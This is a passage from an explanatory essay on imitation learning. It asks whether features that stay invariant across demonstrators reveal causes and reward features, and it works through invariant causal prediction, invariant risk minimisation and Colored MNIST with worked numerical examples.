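# Can differences between demonstrators reveal what they value? Invariance and causal reward features in imitation learning

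## Learning from demonstrations, and what counts as a cause

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on recordings of a demonstrator, such as a human driver, a physician or an existing computer program, doing a task. The literature usually says "expert", but "demonstrator" is the safer word, since a person can supply recordings without being especially good at the task. Engineers use demonstrations when a behaviour is easier to show than to specify. Driving is a standard example, since many people can be recorded driving but hardly anyone could write a formula that scores every traffic situation correctly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that a hand-written objective is hard to get right, that an optimiser can exploit its gaps, and that learning by trial and error may be costly or unsafe for a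 robot that works near people.

However, a recording of someone driving captures much more than the skill. It includes the pedestrian and the wet road, but also the dashboard lights, the season and the driver's habits, and a learner has to work out which of these matter. One proposal is to collect recordings from many demonstrators and keep only the features that relate to behaviour in the same way for all of them. This assumes that incidental circumstances vary from person to person while real causes do not. Whether the inference is sound depends on which of at least two meanings of "cause" is intended.

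### The decision problem

Most work on imitation describes the task as a Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the condition of the road. An action a is an available choice, such as braking or accelerating. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), often called the dynamics, give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The reward R(s, a) measures how good it is to take action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

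Immediate reward alone does not settle which action is best, because an unpleasant step may lead somewhere good. The long-run value of an action, when the agent behaves optimally afterwards, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q. The equation has two separate ingredients. R holds what the agent values, and p holds how the world responds. A change in either one can change the action, and someone who watches only the action cannot see which of them changed.

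Behavioural cloning ignores both ingredients. It fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions by ordinary supervised learning, typically by maximising the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's actions. The method is simple and often works. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound once the policy runs on its own. A slightly misaligned grasp leads a robot to a view that was never in the recordings, where the next error is more likely and larger. Low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success in operation, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes in a survey of the field. One remedy, the DAgger algorithm, runs the learned policy, collects the demonstrator's choice of action in the states it reached, and retrains the policy on those choices.

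Inverse reinforcement learning estimates R instead. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the problem as inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave it the form that much later work adopted, in which the demonstrator maximises a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …, and the learner estimates the weights θ. In this form, a reward feature is any φ with a nonzero weight. More generally, it is a property of situations or actions on which the reward directly depends, so that changing that property alone changes the reward.

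Learning a reward is attractive because the reward can transfer to new environments. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats in the context of self-driving cars. If the dynamics change from p to p′, a learner that holds R can solve the Bellman equation again with p′, whereas one that holds only a table of actions has no equation to re-solve. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a change in transition noise, which is likely to make a learned policy unusable but leaves the reward unchanged. In a worked problem in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy transferred directly to a new environment produced quite meaningless behaviour.

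This argument is about the true reward, but a learner has only an estimate. Many different rewards can explain one policy, and some of them depend on the training dynamics. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) tested transfer from a simulated four-legged robot to a disabled version of it. IQ-Learn's reward scored −1.04 on the disabled robot, while rewards from competing methods scored between 130 and 188. The paper's explanation is that IQ-Learn derives its reward from an estimate of Q, which already combines the reward R with the dynamics p. So it is reasonable to hope that a learned reward will transfer, provided the learner has found the right one.

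### Causes, interventions and environments

The standard tool for stating causal claims precisely is the structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. An accompanying diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl with four variables: the season, how long a lawn sprinkler runs, how much it rains, and how slippery the pavement is. Arrows run from season to both sprinkler and rain, because the farmer waters more in some seasons and it rains more in others. Arrows also run from both sprinkler and rain to slipperiness.

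An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes by hand, written do(sprinkler = 10), deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler. Selecting the days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes is different, because those days cluster in certain seasons and so also differ in rainfall, which affects the pavement too. We can distinguish these two cases using the diagram, but not using a list of correlations alone. For pure prediction, we could even draw arrows from slippery pavement to rain and lose nothing, but those arrows would wrongly imply that drying the pavement could stop the rain.

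A treatment that looks better in observational records can be worse when given to everyone. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments, A and B. Patients' ages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are spread evenly. Physicians give A to patients at 0.8 or above and B to everyone else. A patient on A recovers if their age is below 0.4, and a patient on B recovers only below some lower threshold, say 0.2. In records that omit age, nobody on A recovers and 25% of those on B do, so B looks better. But if everyone were given A, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone were given B. The physicians are the demonstrators here, and the records mislead the learner because they omit the ages the physicians used to choose treatments.

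In this literature, an environment is one source of data, such as one farm, one hospital or one demonstrator. Suppose a second farm has the same pavement but runs its sprinkler on a timer regardless of season. The two farms have different equations for the sprinkler but the same equation for slipperiness, so the distribution of slipperiness given both sprinkler and rain is the same on both farms. Its distribution given the sprinkler alone generally differs, because on the first farm the sprinkler also carries information about rain. Invariance means that, given certain features, the target has the same distribution in every environment. In imitation learning, the target is the demonstrator's action.

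Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the learner is used. The environment can change, as when a car trained in summer drives in winter. The learner can also cause the shift, because during use its own actions determine what it sees next.

That second source of shift makes imitation unusually vulnerable to misleading features. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described cloned policies that fail because they rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well but drives badly. They reproduced this pattern in simulated control tasks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online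 Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that earlier work instead attributed such failures to covariate shift driven by feedback (a change in inputs that the policy itself causes), and considers them an unsolved hazard under either name.

De Haan and colleagues modelled a shift in the state as an intervention on it. On that view, a robust policy must capture how the demonstrator would act if someone set the features by hand, which requires identifying the true causes of the action. This is a good reason to look for those causes, but it doesn't yet give us reason to think they are what the demonstrator values.

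### Predicting, causing and valuing

A driver on a winter road shows the difference. Suppose she values only safe arrival, which brings a reward of 1, while a crash brings 0. She discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per period. Driving fast gets her there in one period and driving slowly in two. Slow driving never ends in a crash, but fast driving does 1% of the time on a dry road and 30% of the time on ice, because ice lengthens the stopping distance.

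On a dry road, going fast is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and going slowly is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so she goes fast. On ice, going fast is worth only 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 and going slowly is still worth 0.81, so she slows down. Ice is a cause of her action in the full interventional sense, because if someone flooded the road on a freezing night and changed nothing else, she would slow down. But ice is not part of her reward, which is 1 for a safe arrival on either surface, and it affects her choice only through p.

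If the car now has winter tyres that cut the risk of a fast crash on ice to 2%, going fast on ice is worth 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, and the driver stops slowing down, although her values have not changed. A cloned policy that responds only to ice still slows down, which is worth 0.072 less by her values. Ice was a cause of the behaviour in the recordings, so the policy made no causal mistake about them. A learner that inferred that she also dislikes going fast on ice, with a value of −0.3, would have matched every choice she made before the change, but it would also slow down now. Only a learner that had inferred that she values safe arrival, and that knew about the tyres, would drive as she does.

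Papers on imitation often shift between three different goals. Predicting the driver's action requires only features that correlate with it in the recorded conditions, so the brake light works as well as any other. Finding the causes of the action requires identifying the variables that the driver's choice directly responds to. Finding the reward features requires identifying the properties that make an outcome better or worse for her. The table gives four features for a driver who values safe arrival and a smooth ride, and who likes a certain song.

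| Feature | Helps predict that she slows | Cause of the action | Reward feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light on the dashboard | yes | no | no |
| Ice on the road | yes | yes | no |
| Rough surface that jolts the car | yes | yes | yes |
| Favourite song, played at random on the radio | no | no | yes |

The example includes the song because a value can leave no trace in behaviour. The song improves the journey by the same amount at any speed, so it raises the Q of every action equally and never affects her choice. Safe arrival matters enormously to her, but it is still in the future when she chooses, so she judges how likely it is from the ice and tyres and sets her speed accordingly. A search limited to what she could see at the time would miss it.

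Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the learner is looking for: a spurious feature predicts the behaviour in the training data but isn't the kind of feature the learner wants. The brake light is spurious whether the learner wants the causes of the action or the reward features. Ice causes the action but isn't a reward feature, so it is spurious only to a learner who wants reward features.

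### Identification and performance

A second distinction, which applies to all three goals, is between identification and good performance, either of which can occur without the other. A quantity is identified when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one possible value for it. Identification does not depend on sample size, because it assumes unlimited data. A learner's policy performs well when it earns a high reward in the conditions where it is used.

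In a small example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a learner watches one car follow another. The driver's action X is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, the resulting distance Y equals X, and the reward is αY for some unknown number α. A policy that chooses X = 1 with probability q earns αq on average. The recordings contain X and Y but no rewards, so every value of α fits them equally well, and the expected reward of a policy is not identified. Cloning still succeeds, because the clone also chooses X = 1 with probability 0.9 and so earns 0.9α on average, the same as the driver, whatever α is.

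The clone's success depends on the road staying the same. If the physics reverses, so that X = 1 now produces Y = 0, the clone earns 0.1α. If α is positive, the better choice is now X = 0, which earns α; if α is negative, X = 1 is better. Before the shift, the clone matched the demonstrator equally well whatever the sign of α. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the sign by assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so, which makes the frequent choice of X = 1 evidence that α is positive, but the inference is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

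A learner can do well across a given range of conditions without identifying the whole reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats these two goals separately. It measures transfer by how much true reward is lost, under given dynamics, when the learner follows the best policy for the estimated reward instead of the best policy for the true one. The aim is to reduce the worst such loss over a set of dynamics. The paper also shows that, under fixed dynamics, some directions of the reward may have no effect on the optimal policy, in which case no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can reveal them. An error in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour under any dynamics in the set causes no loss there, but may cause a large loss under other dynamics. For example, the invented dislike of fast driving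 on ice does no harm until the car's tyres are changed.

Much work on robustness aims at performance directly and makes no claim about causes or values. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes methods that assume no causal model, including some that minimise the worst-case imitation error over a neighbourhood of state distributions around the training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) allows arbitrary shifts in the dynamics and obtains guarantees by letting the learner abstain, using unlabelled trajectories from the new conditions. Causal methods may also identify something other than a reward. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study demonstrators whose decisions depend on quantities that the learner sees only through noisy measurements, and give conditions under which demonstrations alone identify a target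 policy. A method may therefore perform well in a changed environment without recovering what the demonstrators value, so good test performance is only weak evidence that it has done so.

### The question in its exact form

Each of several demonstrators can be treated as an environment with its own distribution of situations and actions. A set of features K is invariant if the probability of each action, given the features in K, is the same for every demonstrator. Must an invariant set, or the intersection of all invariant sets, consist of the features on which the demonstrators' reward depends?

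An important condition is that nobody designed the differences between the demonstrators. By contrast, Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses the dynamics under which the demonstrator performs next, and a researcher with a test car could switch the brake light on by hand and watch what the driver does. Most datasets of human behaviour are not collected this way. The people in them differ in where they live, what equipment they have, what they know and what they want, usually in several of these ways at once.

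The proposed inference therefore assumes that agreement across demonstrators identifies the causes of the action, and that those causes are the reward features. The winter road example casts doubt on the second assumption. If all the drivers have ordinary tyres and value safe arrival equally, they all slow on ice, so ice passes the test. If some have winter tyres, ice alone fails because drivers behave differently on the same ice, but ice and tyre type together pass. The test doesn't identify safe arrival in either case, though it is the one thing all these drivers value.

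## When invariance across environments identifies causes

The claim that agreement across demonstrators reveals the causes of the action has a precise counterpart in statistics, which has been proved under specific conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for the direct causes of a target variable Y by comparing environments. The paper applied ICP to genes and school records, but Y can also be a demonstrator's action, with the features in the recordings as the candidate causes.

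### The test and its guarantee

The method assumes that some set of features K* determines the target in the same way everywhere. In every environment,

Y = g(X_K\*, ε),

where X_K\* stands for the values of the features in K\*, g is the same function in every environment, and the noise ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of those features. The features themselves may have any distribution in each environment. In a structural causal model, the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y and no hidden variable interferes. Such interventions leave the equation for Y alone, so Y still responds to its causes as before.

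K\* is unknown, so the method takes every subset K of the candidates, including the empty set, and tests the hypothesis that K is invariant. The test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, its significance level (5%, for example). The method then reports the features that belong to every set the test did not reject.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature is in K\*. The hypothesis for K\* is true by assumption, so the test accepts K\* with probability at least 1 − α. The method reports only the features shared by every accepted set, so whenever the test accepts K\*, all the reported features are in K\*. This argument relies only on the test of K\*, so the method needs no correction for the number of subsets it tries. Errors on the other subsets can only make it report too few features.

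However, the guarantee covers only the features that the method reports, so a procedure that always reported nothing would also satisfy it. With only one environment, ICP reports nothing, because it has no other environment to compare against and the empty set passes the invariance test. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the reported set but never shrink it, as long as K\* stays invariant in the new ones.

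In simulations, Peters and colleagues found the expected trade-off. They ran ICP at the 5% level on 100 kinds of randomly generated linear model, with 1,000 data sets for each. ICP kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while every other method's error rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the complete set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

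ICP was also tested on yeast, where researchers can check some of its answers by deleting a gene and measuring the others. The data covered 6,170 genes, with 160 samples from normal yeast as one environment and samples from deletion strains as the other. ICP produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that held-out deletions could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and the top eight pairs from each competing method included at most two correct ones. Eight pairs is a small sample, but this is better evidence than a simulation because the data weren't generated to satisfy ICP's assumptions.

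The guarantee also needs a test whose actual error rate matches its stated one. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) applied several tests to the true causes in simulated data, so every rejection was an error. At a nominal error rate of 5%, one plausible design rejected the true causes in 49% of trials under a linear mechanism, and a standard test called the generalised covariance measure rejected them every time. The design Patel adopted had error rates between 6% and 9%. Accurate tests are hard to design because environments must differ for invariance to be informative, but environments that differ a lot contain few comparable cases. A test may then reject a set of causes because the features differ, even when the target responds to them in the same way. In one of Patel's experiments with 1,000 samples, the intersection contained 0.38 false causes on average, because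 the test had sometimes rejected the true set.

### Braking in two cities

A small example shows what the method does with unlimited data and error-free tests. Suppose we have recordings of drivers in two cities, with three yes-or-no features in each frame: whether a pedestrian is in front of the car (P), whether the road has a certain marking (C), and whether a dashboard lamp is lit (T).

- A pedestrian is present in 50% of frames in city 1 and 30% in city 2.
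- In both cities, drivers brake with probability 0.9 if a pedestrian is present and 0.1 if not.
- The marking tends to accompany pedestrians but has no effect on drivers. It matches P with probability 0.95 in city 1 and 0.75 in city 2.
- The lamp responds to the brake and matches it with probability 0.95 in both cities. The recorder logs it in the same frame as the braking.

The first predictor to test is the marking alone. In city 1, out of every 100 frames, 47.5 have both a marking and a pedestrian, and 2.5 have a marking without a pedestrian. So 95% of the marked frames contain a pedestrian, and the probability of braking given a marking is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. In city 2 the numbers are 22.5 and 17.5, so only 56.25% of the marked frames contain a pedestrian, and the probability of braking given a marking is 0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.1 = 0.55. Because the two probabilities differ,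 the test rejects the marking.

The table gives the same calculation for all eight subsets. Each entry is the probability of braking when every feature in the set is present. Invariance also requires the probability of braking to match across cities for every other combination of present and absent features, and it does for the accepted sets.

| Features in the set | City 1 | City 2 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
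| none | 0.50 | 0.34 | no |
| C | 0.86 | 0.55 | no |
| T | 0.95 | 0.91 | no |
| C, T | 0.99 | 0.96 | no |
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| P, C | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| P, T | 0.99 | 0.99 | yes |
| P, C, T | 0.99 | 0.99 | yes |

ICP accepts exactly the sets that contain P, the pedestrian. These sets share no other feature, so ICP correctly returns P alone.

If the goal is accurate prediction, a learner might instead pick the accepted set that predicts braking best. Braking whenever a pedestrian is present matches the driver in 90% of frames, but the set of P and T allows a better rule. The probability that the driver is braking is only 0.32 when a pedestrian is present and the lamp is dark, and 0.68 when there is no pedestrian and the lamp is lit. The lamp is therefore the better guide whenever the two features disagree, so the most accurate rule based on an invariant set is to brake exactly when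 the lamp is lit. This rule matches the driver in 95% of frames in both cities.

This is the brake-light failure that de Haan and colleagues described, and here a test of invariance does not catch it. When the learner drives, the lamp would respond to the learner's own braking. If the car was not braking, the lamp would usually be dark, and the car would drive on even if someone was in front of it. ICP avoids this only because it takes the intersection of all the sets that pass the test. Other methods look for the most predictive invariant set. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods drop an effect of the target if interventions change how that effect arises. For example, suppose the lamp in city 2 matched the brake with probability 0.80 instead of 0.95. The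 probability of braking with a lit lamp and no pedestrian would then be 0.68 in city 1 and 0.31 in city 2. The test would reject every set containing the lamp, and the best remaining rule would be to brake for pedestrians. The same concern applies to objectives used to learn features from raw data.

With the original lamp, if pedestrians are present in 50% of frames in both cities, drivers brake in half of all frames in both, so the empty set passes the test. ICP then returns no causes, because the intersection of the empty set with any other set is empty. The marking still fails the test, at 0.86 against 0.70, so the cities do differ, but not in a way that affects braking. The pedestrian is still a cause of braking, but ICP would not identify it with any amount of further data from these two cities.

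### When the method finds every cause

A variable is a descendant of the target if the target influences it, directly or through other variables, as braking influences the lamp. Patel proves that when the environments differ enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no descendant. The set of direct causes is the smallest of these sets and also their intersection. Larger sets can be invariant because adding an irrelevant feature, such as the marking, keeps the set invariant. In a simulation with eight candidate features, sets made of the true causes plus one irrelevant feature passed the test 92% to 100% of the time.

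The theorem assumes that the target's own mechanism is the same in every environment and that the environments "differ enough" to meet two conditions. The first, which Patel calls descendant activation, is that every set containing a descendant must fail to be invariant across some pair of environments. The original example does not meet this condition because the lamp works the same way in both cities. The second, parent activation, is that every set omitting a direct cause must also fail across some pair. Equal pedestrian rates violate this condition. If only descendant activation fails, the intersection still contains every cause, but the most predictive invariant set may include an effect. If parent activation fails, the intersection may lose some or all of the causes.

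Peters and colleagues give concrete conditions under which ICP finds every direct cause in a linear model with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables. One environment is undisturbed, and any one of the following is sufficient:

- For each candidate feature there is an environment in which an intervention sets that feature alone to a fixed value different from its ordinary mean.
- For each candidate feature there is an environment that changes the noise in that feature alone, either by shifting it or by changing its scale.
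- A single further environment changes the noise in all the candidates at once, by independent random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution.

The detail about the mean in the first condition is necessary. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise and X₂ = −X₁ + e, where X₁ and e are independent and have the same distribution with mean 0. Without intervention, X₁ cancels out and Y equals e plus noise. If an experimenter sets X₁ to its mean, 0, Y is still e plus noise. If the experimenter instead sets X₂ to 0, Y is X₁ plus noise, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test across all three environments, even though the experimenter has intervened on both causes.

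Cancellations like this need finely tuned numbers, and Peters and colleagues expect that much weaker interventions will often be enough. They prove that intervening on one cause can be enough to identify all of them, if every other cause directly influences that cause, it influences none of the others, and the coefficients are not finely tuned. Intervening on an effect of the target, by contrast, only rules out that effect. Rewiring the lamps in one city would rule out the lamp as a cause, but if pedestrian rates were equal across cities, ICP would still identify no causes.

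ICP's output can also be empty when the empty set fails the test. Suppose children are on the street when school is in session, drivers brake for pedestrians, and the only difference between the cities is how often school is in session. Pedestrians and school hours are then each invariant sets on their own, because braking depends on the city only through them. These two sets share no feature, so ICP returns nothing. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a formula for what ICP can find with unlimited data, assuming no hidden variables and no accidental cancellations. ICP reports a direct cause if and only if the environment acts directly on that cause, or the cause directly influences another variable that the environment acts on directly and that affects the target. Pedestrians meet neither condition, because the environment acts directly only on school hours,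 which pedestrians do not influence.

Their alternative takes the union of the smallest invariant sets, meaning those from which nothing can be removed without losing invariance. In this example, the union is school hours and pedestrians. Both cause braking, school hours only indirectly. The union contains only direct or indirect causes, including any that ICP reports. Estimating it from data requires a test that reliably rejects sets that are not invariant, though ICP's guarantee holds without such a test. When pedestrian rates are equal, this method finds no causes either, because the smallest invariant set is empty.

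### Changes to the target, and hidden causes

All these results assume that no environment intervenes on the target's own mechanism. In the example, drivers in both cities must respond to a pedestrian in the same way. Suppose instead that drivers brake for a pedestrian with probability 0.9 in city 1 and 0.7 in city 2. The test then rejects the pedestrian as well as the other seven subsets, so the method reports no causes. Peters and colleagues show that the same happens in general when environments act directly on the target and there are no accidental cancellations. Reporting no causes is a fairly safe way to fail, but the method then cannot tell a true cause from a spurious feature when people respond to that cause differently. The theorem does not establish whether real demonstrators are similar enough to meet its assumption.

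If an analyst assumes only that the target's mechanism stayed the same in all but a few of many environments, the test can accept a set of predictors that is invariant across enough of them. The analyst doesn't need to know where the mechanism changed, but does need more than two environments.

Whether a hidden variable breaks invariance depends on its position in the causal graph. When a driver notices a pedestrian and brakes, for example, the noticing is a hidden mediator, because no camera records it. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a mediator leaves invariance intact, provided that no environment intervenes on it and nothing else confounds the relationship. The recorded feature that acts through the mediator, here the pedestrian, then counts as a direct cause. In a simulation with hidden variables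 that leave invariance intact, the paper's procedure identified the right features in 92% of 50 runs.

A hidden confounder, which influences both a recorded cause and the target, is more serious. In the school example, unrecorded rain could keep pedestrians indoors and also make drivers brake more. Even if it rains equally often in both cities, an empty street is stronger evidence of rain in the city where school is in session more often, so drivers there brake more often when no pedestrian is present. The test therefore rejects pedestrians as the only predictor. It accepts school hours, both alone and together with pedestrians, so ICP reports school hours and omits pedestrians.

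Peters and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show how the guarantee can fail. The feature ICP returns here is only an indirect cause of the action. They prove that, without accidental cancellations, hidden variables can lead ICP to return indirect causes, but never effects of the target or mere correlates such as the marking. If it rained more often in one city than in the other, no set of recorded features would be invariant, and ICP would return nothing.

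Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker test for linear models with hidden confounders. It looks for coefficients that leave an unexplained part of Y with the same distribution in every environment, even if that part is correlated with the features. The coverage guarantee still holds if the environment affects neither the hidden variables nor the target directly. But ordinary regression cannot find these coefficients because the hidden variables bias it, and a brute-force search takes time exponential in the number of features. Borriero and colleagues also prove only a weaker form of invariance when there are hidden confounders, and they assume additional variables, called instruments, to identify the effects.

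### The cost of the search

Three features have eight subsets, twenty have more than a million, and each additional feature doubles the number. Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. P = NP would mean that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

Gu and colleagues consider the simplified problem of deciding whether any set of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in two environments. The input is the exact covariances among the features, and between the features and the target, in each environment, so the difficulty doesn't come from limited data. They show that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

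The proof translates 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. There are eight ways to set the three variables in a clause, and seven of them satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven ways in every clause, plus one extra feature overall, so k clauses become 7k + 1 features. They choose the covariances so that two features cannot belong to the same invariant set if they give the same variable different values. Each non-trivial invariant set then corresponds to exactly one solution of the 3SAT problem.

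Because this correspondence is exact, a 3SAT problem with at most one solution becomes an invariance problem with at most one non-trivial invariant set, and this problem is still hard. The theorem therefore covers the identifiable case, in which adding any feature that improves the prediction would break the invariance. The problem is hard here in a slightly different sense, namely that a fast algorithm for it would give fast randomised algorithms, which succeed with high probability, for all the other problems in NP. Even approximation is hard, since unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within a relative squared error of 1/(20d) of an invariant predictor when one exists, where d is the number of features.

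But this result covers the worst case, and covariances built to encode a logic puzzle may look nothing like those in recordings of drivers. An exhaustive search over a short list of candidates is still feasible. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first reduced the candidates to ten genes for each target, then tested only sets of up to three. This is fast, but any cause that the first step discards becomes a hidden variable.

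The theorem also allows fast methods when the problem has helpful structure. If the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and the environments differ enough to expose the spurious features, Gu and colleagues show that checking each feature separately is enough. More generally, if every true cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k features, their method needs to examine only sets of up to that size. They tried it with k = 2 on daily stock returns, training on two periods and testing on four later ones. For one property company, it explained on average 13% of the variance in the worst of the four periods, compared with 5% for the next best method. The other three methods did worse than predicting zero every day. Nobody knows the true causes of those returns, so this experiment cannot show whether the method found them.

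## Invariant risk minimisation and the conditions under which it fails

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of candidate features, such as pedestrians and road markings. A camera supplies only pixels, and no single pixel causes a driver to brake, so a system that learns from raw images has to construct its features as well as choose among them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training objective that does both at once, without searching through subsets of features.

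### The objective and its practical form

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input X into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction of the target Y. The risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is the average loss of the combined predictor in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that, in every training environment, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than w.

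The problem has two levels because checking a single Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), has no such constraint and minimises the error on the pooled data. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that this rewards using every available correlation, including spurious ones.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average of Y given the features is the same in every environment. ICP requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to match. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best linear predictor based on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while the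 coefficient for X₂ alone changes from 0.952 to 0.976. When both features are used, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so ERM puts most of its weight on X₂. X₁ alone satisfies IRM's constraint, but ICP would reject it because the noise in Y differs between the environments.

Solving the two-level problem exactly is hard. In the practical version, called IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is fixed at the number 1. Training then minimises

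Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If the derivative is not zero in some environment, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the risk there, so w = 1 is not optimal. The number λ sets how heavily this counts against a predictor, and λ = 0 gives ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues found a problem with a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. In their example, as the representation's weight on X₂ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier's coefficient keeps growing to compensate, so the penalty jumps at exactly the representation they want, where that weight is zero.

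They also prove a guarantee for linear models. The target is a linear function of hidden causal variables plus independent noise, and the learner observes a linear mixture of those variables and others, which may be correlated with the noise. The guarantee requires the environments to be in "linear general position". With d input dimensions and a representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent directions), this means two things:

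- There are more than d − r + d/r environments.
- For every nonzero vector x in d dimensions, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Here ε is the noise in the target.

The vector in the second condition describes how the inputs correlate with the prediction errors of a model whose coefficients differ from the causal ones by x. If such a model satisfied IRM's constraint, Φ would have to map this vector to zero in every training environment. But a representation of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, and the vectors from the training environments span more than that. So x must be zero, and a model that satisfies the constraint in the training environments is also invariant in all the others.

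Randomly chosen environments almost always satisfy the spanning condition if there are enough of them, but the number needed can be large. With 10 input dimensions, a representation of rank 5 needs at least 8 environments, and one of rank 1 needs at least 20. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to formulate a similar condition for non-linear representations but could not.

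### Colored MNIST

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" starts from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Digits from 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits from 5 to 9 are labelled 1, and a random 25% of the labels are then flipped. A rule based on shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of images in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone is therefore right 85% of the time across the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

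The table gives the average accuracies over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. IRM's training accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy came within about 6 points of a network that never saw colour. This is a success for IRM, but the test was favourable in two ways. There is only one spurious feature, whose reliability differs between the training environments, and that feature predicts the label better than shape does.

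The choice of settings also helped IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which nobody knows in a new deployment. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and a squared loss. IRM still clearly beat ERM, but the model that scored best on the training objective did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always predicted zero.

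### How many environments a linear model needs

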